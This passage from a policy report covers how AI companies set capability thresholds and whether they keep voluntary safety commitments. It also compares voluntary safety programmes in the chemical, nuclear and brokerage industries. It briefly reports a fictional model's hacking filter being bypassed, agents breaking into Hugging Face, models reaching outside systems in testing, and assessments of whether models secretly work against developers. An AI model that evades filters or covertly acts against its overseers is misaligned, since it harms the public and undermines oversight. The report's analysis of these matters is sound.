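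The test team first gives N4 ordinary tools and records 4 successes in 50 attempts, or 8%. It then gives the model better hacking software and more time, as a well-funded gang would, and records 7 successes, or 14%. An outside evaluator using its own methods records 11 successes in 50 attempts, or 22%.

Northmoor has to act after the second test. With only 50 attempts, a score of 14% is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 7% to 26%, so N4 may already be past the threshold. The outside result makes this more likely.

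Under the Joint Commitment, two reasonable companies could behave very differently at this point and both say that they had "robust" controls. One might stop after the first test, note that the model usually fails, and release it. Its auditor could truthfully confirm that the monitoring worked as intended, because the company had intended to run only the ordinary test. The other company might run all three tests and delay the launch.

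Northmoor has signed the Code, so the test team sends all three results to the chief risk officer, who advises against a general release. The head of product replies that N4 already refuses most hacking requests. Under Northmoor's framework, the chief executive makes the final decision after the board's risk committee has seen the advice. She postpones the launch by a month. Engineers add a filter that blocks hacking requests, and only approved security companies will get a version without it.

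The outside evaluator then tries to get past the filter and succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts. After repairs, the evaluator succeeds in one. Northmoor repeats the risk assessment, the chief risk officer concludes that monitoring can deal with the remaining risk, and the company releases N4. Three months later, a criminal finds another way around the filter and uses N4 to break into a payroll company. Northmoor must send its first report within five days of learning that N4 was involved.

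| Document | Who prepares it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, with the 20% threshold | Chief risk officer's staff | AI Office, unredacted | Within five business days of approval |
| Results of all three cyber tests | Test team and outside evaluator | Chief risk officer, then the AI Office in the Model Report | Before the release decision |
| Record of the decision to delay | Chief executive's office | Board risk committee; AI Office on request | When she decides |
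| Model Report | Chief risk officer's staff | AI Office | By the day of release |
| First incident report | Security team | AI Office and any relevant national authority | Within five days |

The public may see much less. Northmoor must publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive details.

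The Code also lets signatories disagree about where to set a threshold. Another signatory might have chosen 50% and released N4 on time. It would have had to justify that figure to the AI Office, but nothing in the Code rules out 50%.

### How company frameworks differ

Real frameworks have differed at least as much as these invented ones. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared several companies' 2025 frameworks with the Code, and three of them treated cyberattacks in quite different ways:

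- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two cyber thresholds. A model reached "High" if it could, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. High required safeguards before release. Critical also required them during development.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 described its cyber threshold by the result. A model reached it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Crossing it called for stronger security and a written argument, before release, that the remaining risk was acceptable.
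- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had formal thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, which triggered stricter rules on release and security. It had none for cyberattacks, which it listed as an ability to investigate further.

Under these 2025 versions, N4 would probably have reached OpenAI's High level, although the framework gave no success rate, so staff would have had to use their judgement. Google would have needed an estimate of how much real-world harm the model would add. Anthropic's framework would have called for an investigation but would not have triggered a fixed set of safeguards. The comparison is evidence of how far frameworks can differ, but companies revise these documents often, so it may not reflect their current policies.

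OpenAI's approach is easier to test because it describes tasks. Google's is closer to what the public cares about, since a model that can break into a test network may do little harm if defenders have the same model. A framework could combine them by defining its threshold as a task and explaining the harm expected from a model that can do it.

### One set of documents for several frameworks

A company can keep one set of test results, security records and minutes for all governments instead of testing N4 again for each one. It can then use a mapping, a table that matches each outside requirement to the internal document that meets it. Northmoor's record of its cyber tests could support its Model Report in the EU, the framework it publishes in California and an auditor's work under the Joint Commitment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how this can work.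 It is a single document for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code and partly on California's S.B. 53 and the elements that existing company policies share.

Mappings are most likely to fail when two texts use similar words for different things. The Code's outside evaluators test what a model can do, while the Joint Commitment's auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work. A table with one row for "external assessment" would obscure that difference. The report on N4's 22% score would meet the Code's requirement but not the Joint Commitment's, because it doesn't cover whether Northmoor's alarms go off.

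Differences in scope and timing also cause problems. S.B. 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at the payroll company would probably not be reportable in California, although it is in the EU. California generally allows 15 days to report an incident, while the EU allows five for a serious cyber breach, so a company that used California's deadline everywhere could report such a breach ten days late in the EU.

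Mappings also go out of date. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared leading companies' policies with the Code's third draft. The study's Oxford page is dated 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code replaced that draft with a shorter list of commitments. The comparison is still useful as a record of what companies were doing, but a compliance team would have to recheck every row against the final Code.

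Even an accurate mapping shows only that a document exists for each requirement. It can't show that anyone followed the document.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum helps companies turn a promise such as "test for biological risks" into the instructions a test team needs. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024. The Forum brings together specialists from its member companies, publishes technical reports on topics like testing for dangerous abilities and setting thresholds, and funds outside research. Under a 2025 information-sharing agreement, members can also warn one another about threats, weaknesses and worrying abilities in their models. For example, if one company found a new trick that got past its filter, the others could check theirs before criminals tried it.

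This work can affect what the law requires in practice. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of the most advanced models accept as the best available, so methods that the Forum's members agree on are strong candidates, even though the Forum has no public authority. This is efficient because the members run these tests and know which ones work, but it also lets companies influence the standard against which the AI Office judges them. The Code limits that influence by often requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, so members cannot meet those duties by agreeing on easy methods.

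The Forum cannot make a member follow its advice. Its reports are most useful to a test team that already wants to do the work well.

### Common failures

A threshold is useless if no test can detect when a model has crossed it. To apply a threshold such as "gives significant help to attackers", testers have to decide how much help is significant and which attackers to compare. A test can also be too easy, and once every new model gets full marks, the score no longer shows which ones are dangerous. The Code's requirement for measurable tiers helps make thresholds clearer, but a company can satisfy it by measuring something convenient. A safer rule is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever the tests can't rule it out. Companies may resist this rule because it will sometimes delay a harmless model.

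Exceptions are another weak point, because the executives who decide on them are often the ones who want to release the model. The Code separates the chief risk officer from the product teams but does not give that person a veto. In the example, Northmoor's chief executive could have rejected the advice and launched on time if she had been willing to defend the risk as acceptable in the Model Report. Similarly, under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group made recommendations and the company's leaders decided, with a board committee overseeing them. There is a case for leaving the decision with the chief executive, since somebody has to weigh safety against other aims. But a framework could require a board committee to approve any exception in writing before release, so that the person under pressure to launch does not decide alone.

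Frameworks also tend to be strictest about public release, although a model can do harm before then. In the incidents that led to the Joint Commitment, models reached outside systems during testing. A company may also spend months before release using a new model to write its own software, with access to systems that no customer would get. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards before release for models at the High level, but required them during development only at the Critical level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

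The Code covers a company's internal use of its model in principle, and a signatory must stop developing or using a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. But a signatory only has to complete the full assessment and the Model Report before it puts the model on the market. Until then, it may rely on quick tests at trigger points it chose itself. The Joint Commitment requires monitoring during "training and deployment" but doesn't specify whether internal use counts as deployment. To close this gap, a company could run the full assessment before its staff start using the model widely, and set the date for that assessment in its framework.

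## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have mostly kept the promises that are easy to keep and easy for outsiders to check. Their record is worse, or unknown, on promises about security, sharing information with governments and holding back dangerous models. The fullest evidence covers the 2023 White House commitments and stops at the end of 2024, while evidence on the Joint Commitment covers only its first few months. A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened important ones.

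### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, drawing on their wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

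Two of the researchers separately judged all 16 companies on 30 questions, making 480 judgements each and giving a source and a quotation for every one. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and news reports.

The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the judgements, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the initial agreement was good but well short of complete. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Large differences between companies are therefore more reliable than small ones.

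The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points, but it had signed only five months before the evidence closed. The results for individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Result at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | All 16 companies |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 companies, all except Apple |
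| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Average of 83.9% among the eight companies that made such models |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34.4%; eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | Average of 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Share information with government | Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Test for every risk the commitment lists | Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic |
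| Help citizens understand AI | No company |

The 17% average for model weights comes from the paper's abstract. The results text also gives 22.9%, but that can't be right, because with 11 scores of zero and a top score of 66.7%, the average could be at most 20.8%.

OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government through their 2024 testing agreements with the American AI safety institute. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since made similar agreements, so four of the 16 companies would probably earn this point today. The researchers did not count testimony to Congress or sales to government departments.

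The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership itself explains little of this gap, because it helped companies earn only one point, worth 3.3 percentage points, for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. More likely, the members scored higher because they were large developers of advanced models, the kind of company the White House had in mind when it wrote the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar reason why the first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers think the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

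### What a low score means

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it.

The difference between taking precautions and disclosing them matters most for model weights. A developer has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights, and a detailed account of its defences might help a thief. The zero scores given to 11 companies are therefore weak evidence that they left their weights unprotected. Some of those companies also do little model development of their own. Still, companies could have disclosed something. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points by describing some of their precautions, and Anthropic disclosed that it had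 an insider risk programme.

Some scores are too generous. A company that made no models for sound or images still received all four points for marking such content, which added 13 percentage points to its total. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other behaviour worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

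The scores also don't measure how much the pledge changed what companies did. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but a company has to do that anyway to sell a model. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed, or compare it with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges publish a report after about six months explaining what they did to meet each commitment. This would help outsiders distinguish new work from existing work that companies had relabeled.

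In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information, which broadly agrees with the later scores. However, it relied on the companies' short descriptions of their own work.

### How many companies published a Seoul framework

The companies' promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. Only 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by late 2025, although the deadline had passed that February and the promise was easy to keep.

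The number may have risen since then, but a rise would be weak evidence that voluntary promises work. California's S.B. 53 and the EU's Code of Practice now call for frameworks too, so a company that first published one in 2026 could have done so more because of S.B. 53 or the Code than because of its promise in Seoul.

### What the frameworks commit companies to do

To keep the Seoul promise, a company must publish a framework that explains when it would act. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the 12 published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, how it measures them, what it does about them and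 who is in charge. The researchers published a score, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 judgements.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are very low partly because of the standard used. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and some of the equivalents for AI do not exist yet.

The researchers' "peer ceiling" is a fairer comparison. It is the score a company would get if it matched the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. That score was 54%, three times the median. Each of those practices was already in at least one developer's framework, so the others would find it hard to call them impossible, though adopting all of them at once might be expensive.

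The gap was widest for governance, where the peer ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Most had no documented executive in charge of risk, a role that Anthropic described in some detail. The industry's youth is a weak excuse for not appointing one, since doing so requires no new science. It is a better excuse for the low scores on measuring risk, where even the peer ceiling was 39%.

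SaferAI scored what the documents contained and did not test whether companies followed them. A careful company with a thin document would score below a careless one with a thorough document. But the results help explain why it is hard to tell whether companies have kept their promises. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and a company that says it may consider a pause keeps that commitment whether or not it pauses.

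### Promises that companies changed

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without clearly explaining why. They accept that companies may revise their frameworks, because a test that made sense for one model may be useless for the next. But they argue that outsiders cannot tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment unless the company publishes a list of changes with its reasons.

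Anthropic made the best-known change in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 pledge to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, relies more on publishing safety plans and regular risk reports.

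Anthropic reasoned that a careful developer that stops alone may do more harm than good. Less careful rivals would carry on and set the pace, while the developer that stopped would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is the same problem as in the two-developer game, where a company that is careful alone gets the worst result.

Critics answer that a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners, so an exception for close races removes much of the pledge's value. If every developer makes its caution depend on its rivals, they can all lower their standards together, each citing the others as justification. Stelling and colleagues warned of this in 2025, after finding several frameworks that measured risk relative to competitors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer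 Zvi Mowshowitz objects more broadly that Anthropic hopes its good practices will spread to other companies, but its building of ever more powerful models also encourages those companies to go faster.

Anthropic is probably right that a long pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals ignored it. But it had rivals in 2023 too, so this is a better argument for never making the pledge than for dropping it later. The change is also somewhat at odds with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. That promise had no exception for a company in a close race. However, the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they are open about it, and Anthropic announced and defended the change publicly.

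OpenAI had already included a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

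### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 30 November 2026). It had also restricted the release of Mythos in April.

The November measures affected development as well as release. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before staff could use a new frontier model to help build its successors. The company said it had used the time to move more people to safety work and fix over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It promised to extend the training delay if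 it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

These pauses are good evidence that a company under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes accept a delay that no law requires. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market that same month, so a delay risked disappointing new investors. The pauses are weaker evidence that companies keep their promises. No test result had forced Anthropic to stop, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, lists the measures as voluntary actions. He also said that no safety incident or suspected incident had caused the training delay.

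Anthropic also chose how long each pause would last, so it can end one whenever it likes. UNN notes that the company's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommends, though he said the company might lengthen it.

### Whether Anthropic recognised its threshold in time

Under Anthropic's policy, the company reaches one capability threshold when AI's help with AI research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. This threshold is more precise than most, but Anthropic and outsiders still found it hard to say when the company had reached it.

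METR's outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a separate METR study of Anthropic's internal data, which estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

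METR published both documents on 5 November. On 9 November, Anthropic said in a technical report that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. The next day, the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

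This is not clear evidence that Anthropic broke its policy, because the estimates vary too widely for anyone to name the day it crossed the threshold. Anthropic also gave METR far more access than outsiders usually get. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public cannot check the result.

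Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up. The second reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up progress would conflict with promoting caution. But withholding the details also suits Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

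### Early evidence on the Joint Commitment

OpenAI has given the clearest public sign so far of carrying out the Joint Commitment. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, it named four outside organisations that would examine its work from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the accord, where it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls".

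The four organisations have quite different jobs, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

| Organisation | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Narrower than METR had proposed; the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is not final |
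| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are good enough | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's work comes closest to the outside check on controls that the accord calls for. METR's second assessment would also qualify if it goes ahead. Goodfire's work is useful, but it is more like technical help than an audit.

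In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the stronger promise that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Researchers interviewed in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

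OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. This is a fair defence of starting small, but assessors still don't have access similar to an employee's. thezvi concludes that OpenAI has plausibly kept its promise under the accord, which is loosely worded, but not Altman's, which is more specific. He adds that none of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

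It is also hard to know how much credit the accord deserves, because OpenAI might well have started a similar programme without signing it. OpenAI was under pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and California's attorney general sued the company at around the time of the announcement. Anthropic had also promised embedded evaluators before Altman did.

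There is less public evidence about the other five signatories. UNN reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. But McCandlish said that METR's November study of research speed had begun well before the company's pledge on embedded evaluators and was separate from it. A study of research speed also would not show whether the company's controls work.

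None of the accord's deadlines had passed by early December, so a signatory that still had no auditor had not missed a deadline. The government might publish more early in 2027. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump set up in October, is due to report within 120 days, around the start of February. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the report's subject as the general risks and opportunities of AI, so it may not cover whether each company has kept its promises.

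### Why companies kept some promises and not others

Companies have kept precise promises better than vague ones, but they have fallen short on precise ones too. The Seoul signatories knew exactly what to publish and by when, and several published days early. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, perhaps because nobody knew what would count. But half the White House signatories scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, which are as concrete as a published framework.

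Whether companies keep a promise seems to depend at least as much on how it affects their business. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. A pledge to stop development could make a company fall behind its competitors, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as competition grew. Giving outsiders employee-like access would have exposed OpenAI's secrets and internal arguments, and the company offered something narrower. Anthropic's November pauses are an exception, since they were costly and nobody could have forced the company to make them.

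It is harder to judge whether visibility makes companies keep their commitments. Companies seem more likely to act when everyone can see a missed deadline, as the rush to publish before the Paris summit suggests. But Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public, so commitments carried out in public were bound to score higher. Model weights are the best example. Companies have a strong interest in protecting them but little reason to describe how, so their real record on this commitment is probably better than 17%.

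Most of the accord's signatories will probably hire an auditor on time, since the promise is precise and fairly cheap for companies of this size. Publishing unfavourable findings would hurt them much more, and the accord does not commit them to doing so.

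## What happened when other industries ran voluntary safety programmes?

Voluntary safety programmes in older industries have worked best when outsiders could inspect companies and someone could punish those that fell short. The chemical industry's programme at first had no outside inspections or penalties, and its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. Nuclear operators set up a stricter programme backed by a powerful regulator, and their plants became much more reliable, though the regulator deserves some of the credit. Economists still dispute the effect of a voluntary American government programme to cut toxic pollution. Membership in the American system for supervising stockbrokers was once optional and is now compulsory.

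### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The main trade association of American chemical companies created Responsible Care in October 1989 to repair the industry's reputation. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones.

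Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for cutting pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

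King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They could do this because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

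Companies were more likely to be members if their plants were dirtier than expected, or if they were larger or better known. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that looked at changes within each company, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. There is fairly good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, but much weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

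Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole did fall by nearly half over the period, and non-members began to improve faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it. Lenox mainly credited public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Why poor performers join

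The membership pattern that King and Lenox found is an example of adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the companies that most need its good name. Suppose a clean company and a dirty one can both join by signing a code. The dirty company gains more because it faces more lawsuits and protests, and can point to its membership in its defence. As more dirty companies join, membership becomes a weaker sign of good behaviour, and clean companies have less reason to belong. However, King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving Responsible Care. They also note that members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately.

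Companies may also try less hard after they join, because membership reduces the pressure on them. Economists call this moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding. The whole industry shares the damage from a company's failure, so each company has a reason to leave the expensive work to others.

The early programme has a better record on accidents than on pollution. From 1988 to 2001, members' plants polluted an estimated 16% more than comparable plants, but membership appears to have prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants. One possible reason is that companies had their own reasons to follow the safety codes, because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

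### What outside certification changed

The association gradually added outside checks. It introduced a voluntary peer review in 1996, announced independent certification in 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so membership no longer set a company apart. The Duke Chronicle reported that Terry Yosie, speaking for the association, responded to King and Lenox's findings by citing the new management system and a separate security programme with outside verification.

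Certification should have reduced adverse selection by making it harder for careless companies to stay in the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared emissions from members' plants with those from other plants before and after certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so this second study could have missed a small effect.

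The most likely explanation is that auditors were checking the wrong thing. They certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A company with modest goals and tidy records could therefore get a certificate.

The programme still exists. Nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). The council, the original association under a new name, reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45% since 2017, while hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. The number of plants reporting those pollutants rose by 14%, which may explain the increase. Without figures for non-members, neither number shows what the programme achieved.

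### The 33/50 programme

The EPA started the 33/50 programme in 1991 to find out whether voluntary promises could cut pollution faster than regulation alone. It chose 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, and aimed to cut releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. More than 200 companies had made commitments by July 1991 (EPA, 1991).

Companies in the EPA's 33/50 Program set their own goals and timetables and faced no penalty for missing them. The EPA called participation "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008), meaning companies got no extra scrutiny for staying out and no leniency for joining. The main reward was good publicity. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found that public recognition was a strong incentive to join, as was the chance to avoid future costs from lawsuits and regulation.

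Releases fell 55%, from about 1.5 billion pounds in 1988 to 672 million in 1995, and the programme met its 50% target a year early, according to EPA (1999). Only 13% of eligible companies took part, but these 1,294 companies produced more than 60% of the releases in 1988. They cut theirs by 64%, while other companies cut theirs by 40%. Of the 779 companies whose pledges the agency could measure, 186 fell short.

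Much of this fall might have happened without the programme. Companies outside it made 26% of the reductions reported by 1994, and 40% came before the programme began, according to *Toxic Substances*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The largest percentage cuts were in chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which the United States was phasing out under an international treaty. But releases of the other chemicals still fell by half, so the treaty explains only part of the fall.

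The EPA figures also allow a rough comparison of how fast each group was cutting releases before and after the programme began:

| | Average yearly fall, 1988–1990 | Average yearly fall, 1990–1995 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% | 3.8 points |
| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% | 4.9 points |

The participants were already cutting releases three times as fast as the others before they were invited to join. Both groups then sped up, the non-participants slightly more. This calculation doesn't adjust for company size or the chemicals each company used. It could also understate the programme's effect if non-participants cut their releases for fear that new rules would follow if the voluntary approach failed. But it is a good reason not to attribute the whole gap between 64% and 40% to the programme.

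Economists who made such adjustments disagree about whether the programme worked. Madhu Khanna and Damon allowed for differences between companies that joined and those that did not, and still found that participation reduced releases. Bi and Madhu Khanna (2012) reached a similar result using plant-level data, although the effect was weaker in some versions of their analysis. Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2011) asked whether emissions fell below the level they would have reached anyway, and Vidovic and colleagues list that work among the studies that found the programme ineffective. The programme probably brought forward some cuts at some plants, but nobody has established how many.

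### Nuclear power and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant. They had good reason to fear one another's mistakes, since a second serious accident could have led the government to close even well-run plants.

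About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes experienced staff from other operators, watches control room crews, examines maintenance and interviews employees. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It shares the ratings with chief executives but not the public, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it.

A poor rating also costs an operator money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the operators jointly own, takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. The operators would all help pay for a careless member's accident, so they have a direct interest in honest ratings.

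INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. INPO can also pressure a company's board. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO later told the owner's board that the recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's chief executive and president soon left.

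Confidential ratings help inspectors because staff may speak more freely when their words will not be published. But they also prevent the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient. The NRC reduces this problem by inspecting plants itself.

Emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. According to King and Lenox, the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Researchers cannot easily separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and every plant belonged to INPO, which left no non-members for comparison. The system also failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant without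 catching the damage in time.

### How FINRA supervises stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Its predecessor registered with the government in 1939, under a law that let brokers regulate themselves with oversight from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all firms that trade with the public. The predecessor merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. Members' fees pay for most of its work.

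FINRA staff draft a rule with advice from committees that include people from the industry. If FINRA's board approves, the proposal usually goes to the SEC, which invites public comments and can reject it. The SEC also inspects FINRA. Industry supplies knowledge and money, but the SEC, a public agency, makes the final decision on most rules.

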